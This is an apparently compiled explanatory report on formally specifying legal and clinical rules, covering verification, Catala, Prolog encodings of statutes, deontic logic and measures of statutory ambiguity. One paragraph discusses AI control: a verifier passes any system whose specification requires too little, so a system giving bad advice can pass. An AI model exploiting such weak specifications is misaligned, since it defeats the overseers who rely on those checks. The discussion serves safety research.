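# How much of legal and clinical reasoning can be formally specified

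## What does it mean to specify professional judgment formally?

A formal specification is a statement of what counts as a correct result, precise enough for a machine to check without further interpretation. Engineers write them for circuits and for software that must not fail. For several decades, computer scientists, lawyers and doctors have tried to do the same for professional work by turning tax statutes, lines of precedent and treatment guidelines into rules that a computer can apply to a case. Their success depends heavily on what they are trying to specify. A speed limit can be fully specified in one line of code, but a one-line rule requiring safe driving would still leave open what counts as safe.

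Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a single output, meets its formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the specification as a description of what a program should do, and verification as the check that the program does it. Tests perform that check on finitely many inputs, while a proof covers every possible input. This is useful in law and medicine because no set of test cases will contain every future taxpayer or patient. A more modest benefit is that exact notation often reveals requirements that customers had left implicit, according to Formal Methods Europe, an association that promotes these techniques. This could help people who draft statutes even without a proof.

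### What a machine check establishes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure for formal verification. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the system has the property in that environment. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. The procedure is entirely mathematical, so it doesn't check whether the models match the real system and its surroundings, or whether the property is the one people wanted.

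Pure mathematics shows the division most clearly because the physical world hardly enters into it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof in Lean, 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.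 Software could make all of these checks, but someone also had to confirm that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for this the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read it.

Such reading catches mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The reading can also take a long time. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not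 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Attempting a proof exposes an error like the one about Fermat, since nobody can prove a false statement, but it doesn't expose a specification that requires too little. Lahiri discusses such a specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it required only that everything in the output appear in both lists and that the output contain no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list meets both requirements, so a verifier would correctly pass it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the specification by requiring every shared element to appear in the output.

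According to Lahiri, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Software can help the user check a specification by testing it on examples. The specification should accept correct outputs and reject ones that a tester has deliberately altered. For a statute, the equivalent would be a set of worked cases with agreed answers, though people presumably agree on fewer cases when the wording is looser.

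A correctness proof needs more assumptions once the program runs on a physical machine. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the most thorough correctness proofs in existence. Its assumptions, listed in *What the Proofs Assume*, include the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code for one processor family and some 1,200 lines that start the system up, hardware that works as the model predicts, the consistency of the logic and the soundness of the proof checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's core and in other proof checkers in the summer of 2026, once AI models became good at finding them. The remedy was to build checkers that themselves come with proofs, but no comparable remedy exists for faulty hardware. The seL4 developers also warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A verified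 prescribing program would likewise have to assume that the blood sample came from the right patient.

### Four steps in one decision

When a judge, an official or a doctor decides a case under a written text, four different things happen, which discussions of "formalising" the decision tend not to distinguish. *Encoding* is translating the natural-language source into formal rules. *Fact classification* is deciding whether the facts of the case satisfy a term in a rule, such as "vehicle" or "severe symptoms". *Inference* is deriving a conclusion from the encoded rules and the classified facts. *Adequacy* is whether the rule gives the right result in the case.

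A speed limit of 100 km/h is trivial to encode as a rule that a driver commits an offence if their speed is greater than 100. Fact classification requires a working speed camera and some confidence that the car was on the stretch of road where the limit applies. If the reading is 112, inference is a comparison of two numbers. Adequacy is harder to achieve. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) mentions the driver who speeds to get a sick friend to hospital, whom a court may well excuse. The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, since a driver who does 95 in thick fog stays within the limit despite the danger.

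A programmer can also encode the duty to drive safely, as the rule that a driver commits an offence if not *safe(driving)*. The encoding is faithful, and inference from it is as reliable as inference from the speed limit. All the difficulty lies in deciding whether the driving is *safe*, given the fog, the traffic, the tyres and the sick friend. There is less to say about adequacy, because whoever decides this has already weighed most of what would make the result right or wrong.

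Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and a duty to drive safely a standard. A rule specifies in advance which facts trigger it, whereas a standard leaves someone to judge that in each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them largely as one of cost. Rules cost more to make because the lawmaker must settle their content before anyone acts, and standards cost more to apply because their content is settled afterwards. This trade-off remains when a standard is formalised. A programmer who replaces "safely" with a table of speeds for each kind of weather has to settle the content in advance, as a lawmaker would, and the resulting rule will catch some safe drivers and miss some dangerous ones.

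The clinical pair is "no metformin if eGFR is below 30" and "offer treatment if clinically appropriate". Metformin is a common diabetes drug that can raise the risk of a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood in people with poor kidney function. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate of how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Laboratories calculate it from facts about the patient and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The threshold of 30 comes from a safety notice by the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016).

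The inference step is as simple here as it is for the speed limit, but encoding the rule requires decisions, such as which equation to use. The FDA's notice lists the additional inputs to the estimate as "age, sex, race and/or weight", and equations with different inputs can put the same patient on different sides of 30. Classifying the facts requires deciding which reading counts. The notice calls for a measurement at least once a year, so a patient's latest figure may be a 34 from eleven months ago, and the kidneys may have got worse since.

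The history of the threshold shows that a rule can be precise without being adequate. The previous American label used a cut-off based on creatinine level alone, which was just as precise and as easy to program. Professional guidelines supported metformin for many patients whom that label excluded. In a 2015 news release, Penn Medicine reported an estimate that relaxing the restriction might put another 560,000 people with an eGFR between 30 and 60 on the drug. The FDA then reviewed the studies, concluded that metformin is safe in mild kidney impairment and in some moderate cases, and changed both the measure and the limits. A program that enforced the old rule could have been formally proved correct and still have withheld a useful drug from some patients who could safely take it.

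"Offer treatment if clinically appropriate" is like the duty to drive safely. It can be written as one line of code, but all the medical judgment is left to a single predicate, *appropriate*. Real documents mix rules like this with rules that a computer can apply by itself. Under the same FDA notice, a prescriber should "assess the benefits and risks of continuing treatment" if a patient's eGFR falls below 45 while on metformin, and in the next sentence a fall below 30 means stopping the drug. A computer can detect the fall below 45, but it can then only alert the doctor to make that assessment.

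### Exceptions and open texture

Korobkin regards rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum. What moves a norm along that spectrum matters a good deal to anyone who wants to encode it. A rule with listed exceptions is still a rule, only a longer one, but if courts keep adding exceptions that nobody could have predicted, it moves towards a standard. Precedent can also move a standard towards a rule. A law may require landlords to provide "habitable" flats, which is a standard, but once courts treat any flat without heating as uninhabitable, that part of it works as a rule.

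Most legal and clinical rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default and give way when an exception applies. In a defeasible system, a new fact can remove a conclusion, whereas in ordinary mathematical logic a proved conclusion survives any further information. For example, a driver who was speeding committed an offence by default. Learning that there was a medical emergency defeats that conclusion, and learning that an ambulance was already at the door may reinstate it. *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law* (Sartor, 2023) models legal interpretation with inferences that counterarguments can defeat and further arguments can reinstate. Formal languages can represent this structure well if somebody has written the exceptions down, and some, such as Catala, a programming language for legislation, are built around it.

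A term has open texture when, in some cases, its meaning does not settle whether it applies. (Some empirical studies use the phrase more widely, for any vague, ambiguous or contested wording.) The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and philosophers still dispute whether better drafting could ever eliminate it. It affects rules as well as standards, and it can affect words that few drafters would expect to cause trouble, such as "driving". The Swiss Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether a driver who unbuckles a seat belt at a red light does so "while driving", and held that the driver does.

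Whether professional judgment can be formalised depends on which part of it is meant. Inference nearly always can be, given the rules and the classified facts, and software has done it reliably for decades. Rules can always be encoded in a trivial sense, because a programmer can turn any difficult phrase into an undefined predicate. Faithfulness, or how closely the formal version matches its source in meaning, is harder to achieve. Classifying facts takes little judgment for a laboratory value but a lot for "severe symptoms". Adequacy, or whether a rule gives the right result, is hard to formalise because a machine could check it only against a separate formal statement of the right result. Anyone who had that statement could use it as the rule, and would then have to ask whether that rule was adequate.

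### Why a trained model is not a specification

A hospital might try to avoid all this by training a model on thousands of past prescribing decisions and letting it decide. The model would be mathematically precise, but that wouldn't make it a specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, which draws on the work of Raymond Turner, something is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a system doesn't match its specification, engineers repair the system, but if a descriptive model doesn't match what it describes, they repair the model. If the hospital gave its model this jurisdiction, every output would be correct by definition. But if the model recommended metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 12, everyone would call that a mistake, which shows that they would be judging the model by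 some other standard.

The training data is a better candidate for a specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls such data an implicit specification, but not a mathematically precise one. The data gives answers for the labelled cases but leaves open how to extend them to other cases. Even the labels may be in doubt, because people may disagree on the correct prediction for a single input, as *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out. The paper adds that developers of machine-learned components expect some wrong answers.

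Writing the missing definition by hand runs into what *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the grounding problem. An engineer can define "pedestrian" in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head, but each of those terms needs its own definition, and the camera supplies only pixels. Recognizing a pedestrian is an example of the fact-classification step, and "vehicle" and "severe symptoms" are hard to define for the same reason.

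Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than that of the component that recognises objects. The car must keep a minimum distance from anything while it moves. This property is easy to state without mentioning the learned component, but proving it still requires assumptions about that component. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states these in a "perception contract", which sets out the range of readings the component may give in each true state of the world. Researchers test on data whether the component meets its contract, because they cannot prove it. A hospital could similarly wrap its model in a program that blocks every metformin order when the recorded eGFR is below 30. Someone could prove that the block always works, but the proof would not show that the record is accurate or that the model's other advice is good.

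This is also why the question matters for AI safety. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems depend on proofs about what those systems will do, but such a proof guarantees only what its specification states. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that as AI models improve at writing code and proving it correct, the specification becomes the barrier. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the related point that a theorem prover can judge code and proofs automatically only once the specification has captured what the user wanted. For an AI system that gives legal or medical advice, somebody would have to write down what good advice is. If that specification requires too little, a system that gives bad advice can still pass the check, as the empty list did.

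## Which parts of statute law can be written as a program?

Statutes are a good place to look first for rules that a machine can check, because a legislature has already written them down. Many statutes are essentially definitions, such as who is a citizen, what counts as income or which building work needs a permit, and these can often be turned into code fairly directly. Lawyers and programmers have worked on this since the 1950s, and they have usually found exceptions harder to handle than arithmetic.

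### Drafting with logic

The American lawyer Layman Allen wanted drafters to use logic whether or not a computer would process the result. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) blamed much of the litigation over statutes, contracts and wills on unintended ambiguity. He proposed that drafters break a provision into numbered elementary statements, put the conditions above a horizontal line and the consequences below it, and mark exactly how the statements connect.

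Even the word "if" is ambiguous in a statute, because "if P, then Q" leaves open whether Q can also follow from something other than P. According to Allen, courts often hold that it can, and just as often that it cannot. To separate these readings, Allen drew one line for "if" and two for "if and only if", and kept the ordinary words for legislatures that wanted to leave the point open. Longer sentences are more ambiguous, and one with two conditions and two consequences, all joined by "and", can stand for any of at least twenty pairs of simpler rules.

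This notation clarifies how the parts of a sentence fit together, but not what the parts mean. One of Allen's examples is a rule from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the rule, one party's breach discharges the other party's duty if the breach is "so material as to justify a refusal" to perform that duty. In Allen's notation, the whole condition becomes a single statement, P, and the discharge becomes Q. A reader can then see that Q follows from P, but still has to work out which breaches are material enough.

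### A nationality law in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a real statute into rules that a computer could run. They picked the 1981 Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, free of case law. They used Prolog, a language in which a program is a collection of rules of the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the Act becomes, roughly:

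*x* acquires British citizenship on date *y* if *x* was born in the UK on *y*, and *y* is on or after the day the Act came into force, and *x* has a parent who on *y* is a British citizen or settled in the UK.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It prompts the user for any fact it can't derive, such as Peter's date of birth, and can show which rules it used.

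The team encoded the Act by trial and error, because they repeatedly had to revise their versions of earlier sections when they reached later ones. Under section 50(9), for instance, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

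Exceptions were mostly easy to program. Section 11(1) made certain people citizens on the day the Act came into force, and section 11(2) excluded some of them. The program adds a condition to the first rule: *not* [section 11(2) prevents *x* from acquiring citizenship]. Prolog treats "not Q" as true whenever every attempt to prove Q fails, which logicians call negation as failure. This is safe only if the program covers every way in which Q could be true. Negation as failure also settles Allen's question about "if" automatically. When all the listed routes to citizenship fail, the program concludes that the person isn't a citizen, so each list of "ifs" works as an "if and only if". Sergot and colleagues point out that this would be a mistake if some other law offered another route.

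The provision for abandoned babies was harder to program. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so negation as failure leads it to conclude that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and doesn't give the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The team had to distinguish between failing to prove that a parent qualifies and proving that neither does. Their program checks for the second only when the user has identified both parents, and it then asks the user about the parents' status.

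The user also has to judge vague phrases that the Act doesn't define, such as "being of good character" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues suggest that a program can assume such a phrase applies and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The program then does the inference and rightly leaves a person to classify the facts. The vague phrases in this Act appear only at the lowest level of detail, and most of what decides citizenship is concrete, such as dates and places of birth. The team found less ambiguity than they had expected. However, they never meant to build a working system, and they tried the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

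### General rules and exceptions

The rule about abandoned babies has the form "conclude P unless somebody shows that P is false". Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, gives that form a precise meaning. A default is written *a* : *b* / *c*, which means that if *a* holds and *b* is consistent with everything known so far, we can conclude *c*. In the case of the baby, *a* is "*x* is a newborn found abandoned in the UK", and *b* and *c* are both "*x* has a qualifying parent". If the parents are found and neither qualifies, *b* is no longer consistent with the facts, so the conclusion no longer follows. A later version, prioritised default logic, ranks the defaults so that a specific default can override a general one when both apply.

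Sarah Lawsky, a tax-law professor, argued in "A Logic for Statutes" that the prioritised version suits statutes best. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, agreed and built a programming language on it. Their reason is that a statute usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards, sometimes many paragraphs later. Programmers tend to test for special cases first and leave the general case until last, so they have to rearrange a statute to write it in an ordinary programming language. When the legislature then amends one paragraph, it may be hard to tell which lines of code should change.

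A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed by the code for it. A programmer can define the same quantity several times, each time under a different condition, and can mark one definition as an exception to another. When the program runs, it uses the general definition if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. If two unranked exceptions apply, it stops with a conflict error, even if both would have given the same answer. The choice between two exceptions is a legal question, and the error prevents a programmer from settling it by accident.

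Before a Catala program can run, a compiler has to translate it into a conventional language. Merigoux and colleagues proved the most delicate step of that translation correct in F*, a tool for writing and checking proofs. The proof took about 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work, and while writing it they found that the theorem they first planned to prove was false. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language. The compiler also doesn't run the verified code itself, so they compared the two versions, each about 100 lines long, side by side. A proof about the compiler also can't show that the Catala code interprets the statute correctly.

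People have to read the statute and the code together to make sure the code is faithful to the law, so Catala's designers expect a programmer and a lawyer to write it as a pair. They showed some code to 15 law graduate students in Paris, who were fairly positive about following it but gave mixed answers when asked whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law says. The designers attribute this to unfamiliarity with American tax law, which is plausible, though the question is demanding anyway. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a research project on computational law, raises a different objection. The people who write the code usually have no authority to decide what a statute means, and a later court ruling can change its meaning without changing the text beside the code.

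Encoding a law afresh can expose errors in existing software. Merigoux and colleagues encoded all of French family benefits, which are governed by 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program agreed with the official online simulator on their test cases. They then read the simulator's source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that it omitted the rule exempting one-child families in France's overseas territories from the income cap. The test cases had not revealed the bug, presumably because none involved such a family. OpenFisca's developers fixed it after being told.

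The French administration has tried Catala but, as far as public sources show, has not yet relied on it. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the national family-benefits fund and one with the tax directorate. OCaml's *Catala*, a software catalogue page for the language, still describes it as a research project with an unstable compiler.

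### Selling a house under section 121

Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their running example. A lawyer working with them considered it one of the hardest sections in the code. The section lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from income tax. Under paragraph (a), the seller must have owned the home and used it as a principal residence, each for a total of at least two years in the five years before the sale. A regulation fixes a year at 365 days, so each test requires 730 days. The two periods needn't overlap, since someone could live in a house as a renter for two years and then buy it.

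Paragraph (b)(1) caps the tax-free gain at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) replaces that figure with $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint return if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years. In the notation behind Catala, the cap is

⟨ ⟨ (b)(2)(A) applies :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

The exception is on the left and the general rule is on the right, with the condition "true" because it always applies. If the programmer forgot to mark the second figure as an exception, a qualifying couple would have two caps and the program would stop with a conflict error. For couples who don't meet the conditions in (A), paragraph (B) works out a limit for each spouse as if they weren't married and adds the two.

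Suppose that several sellers each make a gain of $320,000.

| Seller | Tax-free gain | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single, owned and lived in the home for three years | $250,000 | $70,000 |
| Couple filing jointly, one owned it and both lived there for three years | $320,000 | $0 |
| Same couple, but only one of them lived there | $250,000 | $70,000 |
| Single, three years, but used the exclusion for another home 18 months ago | $0 | $320,000 |
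| Single, owned and lived in the home for 365 days | $0 | $320,000 |

All of these answers follow mechanically from dates, amounts and marital status, once someone has established which home was the "principal residence".

The seller in the last row may still get some relief under section 121(c), which gives a reduced exclusion to people who sold before completing the two years because of a change in their place of employment, their health or "unforeseen circumstances". The reduced cap is easy to calculate, since it shrinks in proportion to the time the seller completed, or to the time since the last tax-free sale if that is shorter. For 365 days it is $250,000 × 365/730 = $125,000, which leaves $195,000 to tax.

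A program can only partly decide whether the seller's circumstances were unforeseen. Under Treasury regulations, they were if the main reason for the sale was an event that the seller could not reasonably have anticipated before buying the home and moving in. The regulations also list events that qualify automatically, including divorce and the birth of twins, and a program can check that list. But if the seller left because the neighbours opened a drumming school, somebody has to judge whether a reasonable buyer would have expected that, and the seller's taxable income differs by $125,000 depending on the answer.

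Merigoux and colleagues encoded the section as far as paragraph (b)(4), about 15% of it, in four two-hour sessions. They were confident that Catala could express the remaining special cases. They are probably right about the structure, since a programmer can make *unforeseen_circumstances* a yes-or-no input, like *safe* in the rule about driving.

### Duties that follow from broken duties

Statutes determine statuses, such as citizenship, and amounts, such as tax-free gains, but they also impose duties that people can break. Ordinary logic has no convenient way to express that something ought to be true but isn't. Deontic logic adds an operator for obligation. O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, and *p* is permitted if its negation isn't obligatory.

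The operator runs into difficulties with duties that arise because someone has broken another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to them in 1963. Suppose that a company must keep its customers' data secure. If it does so, it must not alarm them with a breach notice, but if it fails, it must send them one. The company then has a leak. With *s* for "the data is secure" and *n* for "the company sends a notice", one natural translation is:

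- O(*s*)
- O(*s* → not *n*)
- not *s* → O(*n*)
- not *s*

Standard deontic logic treats an obligation as something true in every ideal world. In every ideal world the data is secure, so nobody sends a notice, which means the company must not send one. But the last two lines imply that it must send one. The standard system doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so a sensible set of rules becomes inconsistent as soon as the company breaks one of them.

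Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by treating conditional duties as rules that apply only when certain facts hold. The rule against sending a notice applies only if the data is secure, and a duty to keep it secure doesn't make it so. After the leak, the program concludes that the company has broken its duty to keep the data secure and must now notify its customers. Some versions write the two duties as a chain, *s* ⊗ *n*, which means "keep the data secure, and failing that, send a notice". A program can then distinguish a company that notified its customers after a leak from one that didn't.

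Rules in this logic can also override one another, much as they do in Catala. For example, European data-protection law excuses a company from telling the people affected by a leak if the leaked data was properly encrypted. Someone encoding this law would add a rule permitting the company not to notify them in that case, and rank it above the duty to notify.

Many programs don't need deontic logic. If software only reports whether a duty exists, "must notify" can be one more yes-or-no output. Deontic logic becomes useful when the software must also work out what happens after a breach. Languages built for tax and benefits tend not to include it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a formal language for statutes that extends Catala with operators for duties, permissions and time.

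### Searching encoded law for gaps and conflicts

Once a statute is in a formal language, software can check it for faults without waiting for a real case. Allen did something similar by hand, using a truth table to prove that two sections of the US tax code were equivalent. Mistakes in software that applies legal rules can be expensive. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) cites Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and $2.2 billion in unplanned government spending.

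The CUTECat tool generates test cases for Catala programs. It runs a program on one set of inputs and records which conditions were true. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses an SMT solver to find inputs that fit the new combination. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. CUTECat repeats this process until it has no paths left to try or runs out of time.

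Goutagny and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20%, households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. CUTECat starts with a household that has no income and no children, which pays the 10% rate. It then changes the condition on children, which produces a household with no income and three children. Both exceptions apply to this household, so the program stops with a conflict. Two more cases cover the remaining combinations. The conflict comes from the invented law, which doesn't specify which rate applies to poor families with three or more children, rather than from a programming mistake. A lawyer might choose the rate that favours the taxpayer, and the programmer could then rank the exceptions accordingly.

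In under seven hours, the tool produced 186,390 test cases for the Catala version of the French rules on housing benefits for tenants, and it found one conflict. The law has separate rules for people who share a flat and people who rent a single room, and it is unclear which apply to people who share a single room. Denis Merigoux had already noticed this while writing the code and asked the authorities about it. They thought the situation unlikely to arise and gave no interpretation, so the conflict remained.

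Finding one known problem in mature code is little evidence of how many problems the tool would miss, so the researchers damaged the program in 20 different ways, by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat caught all 20, in about half a second each on average. That is a good result for faults that leave a case with no rule or with two, but an incorrect number does neither. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that when Merigoux's team first encoded the housing benefits, they found an executive order that gave a figure as €459 instead of €59.47. The government corrected the order in July 2022. CUTECat wouldn't flag an error like that by itself, although a lawyer checking the test cases might notice it.

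A statute that counts in months may not settle whether one month after 31 January is the last day of February or the first of March. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, built a check into Catala's compiler that tries to prove that the choice doesn't affect the result. If the choice does affect it, someone has to find or supply a legal rule for rounding the date.

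### The law that already runs as code

Governments were putting law into software before languages like Catala existed. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how France has computed income tax since the 1990s with software in a purpose-built language. By Merigoux's count, the main income-tax program had about 100,000 lines of code in 2022, the unemployment-benefit system 1.3 million and the systems of the family-benefits fund 6.9 million, though most of this code presumably does things other than state the law. Such programs can do well in independent checks. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that the modern compiler for the French tax code passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018.

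Encoded law is also in daily use for permits. The Dutch government runs an online portal, the Omgevingsloket, where people can check whether a project that affects their surroundings needs a permit. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, collected 95 of the decision models behind it to test whether a language model could write them. Fifty of the models determine which rules an activity falls under, such as a duty to notify the authorities or a need for a permit. The other 45 check whether a notification or application contains what it should.

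The model for wind turbines tests four yes-or-no conditions. The owner has to notify the authorities in advance if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. The average model is bigger, with about 66 rules, but about 90% of the rules in the collection test only a single condition. Up to about half of the nodes in these models only pass a value along, which makes the models look more complex than they are. None of the models covers whether the authority should grant the permit, which is where one would expect most of the judgment to be.

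Taxes, benefits and permit checks share three features: the answer is an amount or one of a few categories, there are enough cases to justify the cost of programming, and the inputs are mostly already recorded or easy to look up, such as an income, a birth date or the width of a rotor. Good rules can still produce bad results if those inputs are wrong, as they often were in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged incomes. Where the wording is open to interpretation, two careful people may encode the same text differently.

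The relevant rule may also be hard to find. Bae encoded the Korean definition of a small or medium enterprise, which depends largely on revenue and assets, and compared the results with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The program agreed with the companies 83–86% of the time. Agreement rose to 89–90% when Bae added one transitional provision, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. That provision is in the addenda at the end of a decree, not in the main text of the law.

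Bae also examined German rules under which hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures each year to keep offering them. A program can compare a hospital's record with the minimum. However, whether a hospital below the minimum may continue can depend on whether its insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that could still offer the procedure rose from 34% to 64%. A program that checked only the minimum would have wrongly excluded about a third of those sites at the start of that period and nearly two-thirds at the end.

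## How much statutory wording is open to interpretation, and do encoders agree on it?

The German hospital rules leave people to decide whether doubts about a forecast are "justified" and "substantial", and most statutes contain some wording like this. Researchers have tried to measure how much there is, which would help anyone deciding whether to encode a law. They have also given the same legal text to several people, or to several language models, to encode and compared the resulting programs.

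### Counting open-textured words

For *The challenge of open-texture in law* (*Artificial Intelligence and Law*, 2024), Guitton and colleagues had 26 participants, most of them law students, search four European instruments for open-textured words: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the directive on data held by law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The study uses "open texture" in the wide sense that includes ambiguous and contested wording. A word counted if it could stand for more than one quantity, had a broad range of meanings, lacked an agreed definition or presupposed particular values. These criteria are broad enough to include "month" as well as "liberty", because months have between 28 and 31 days.

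In the main test, 20 law students worked in pairs, and both members of a pair read the same 5,000 words or so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers each flag a fifth of the words in a text. By chance alone, they would both flag 4% of the words and both pass over 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

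When the students worked alone, the average kappa was 0.24. Each student then received the words that only their partner had flagged, and the average rose to 0.70. This second round could only bring the two lists closer together, because it asked students only which of their partner's words to add to their own list. They gave much the same mix of reasons in both rounds, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting everything. Still, it is easier to see that a word is vague once a colleague has pointed it out.

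Even 0.70 is not especially high. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites a guideline that scores between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The guideline comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure. The paper adds that people often agree less when labeling legal documents than when labeling other texts.

Guitton and colleagues then counted a clause as open-textured if it contained at least one listed word. By this measure, 59.9% of the clauses in the four instruments were open-textured using the list compiled by two students and two of the researchers, and 65.9% were using the list from the 20 students. The result depends heavily on how many people must agree before a word is listed, as the figures for the GDPR show.

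| Which words go on the list | Number of words | GDPR clauses containing one |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners flagged the word independently | 106 | 48% |
| Both accepted it after seeing each other's words | 465 | 65% |
| At least one student flagged it | 761 | 74.8% |

No row is obviously correct. A team of programmers who must agree on a reading might prefer the middle row. The last row better suits a lawyer looking for something to dispute, who needs only one person to find a word unclear.

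Most of the study's biases push the figures up. The researchers chose instruments they expected to be full of open-textured words, so the results can't be applied to a tax schedule. A single vague word makes a whole clause count as open-textured, however small its part in the clause, and the first list includes words as ordinary as "activity" and "ability". The participants also looked only at the text of each instrument, so a term the courts had settled long ago would still count as open.

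There is also a bias toward underestimating how much wording is open to interpretation, because nobody can list the words that will become contested later. Few readers would have flagged the Texas rule that reserves some lanes for cars carrying at least two people. But when a driver who was 34 weeks pregnant was ticketed for using one, she argued that her unborn child counted, given that the Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

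Language models can do this flagging cheaply. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton et al., 2025), two models searched the GDPR and 12 people assessed the output. GPT-3.5-turbo reached an F1 score of 0.84 and Llama 2 reached 0.67. (F1 combines the share of flagged terms that are correct with the share of correct terms that the model flags.) Both models are now far out of date, but a newer one wouldn't remove the main difficulty. The human annotators again agreed poorly with one another, which limits how closely any model can match their answers.

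### From vague words to disputed cases

Another way to measure ambiguity is to look at how people apply a text. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give raters a set of cases, ask whether a policy permits each one and whether it prohibits it, and combine the two answers. If *x* is the average support for "permitted", the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 if everyone gives the same clear verdict, 0.64 if the raters split 80 to 20, and 1 if they split evenly. A policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases.

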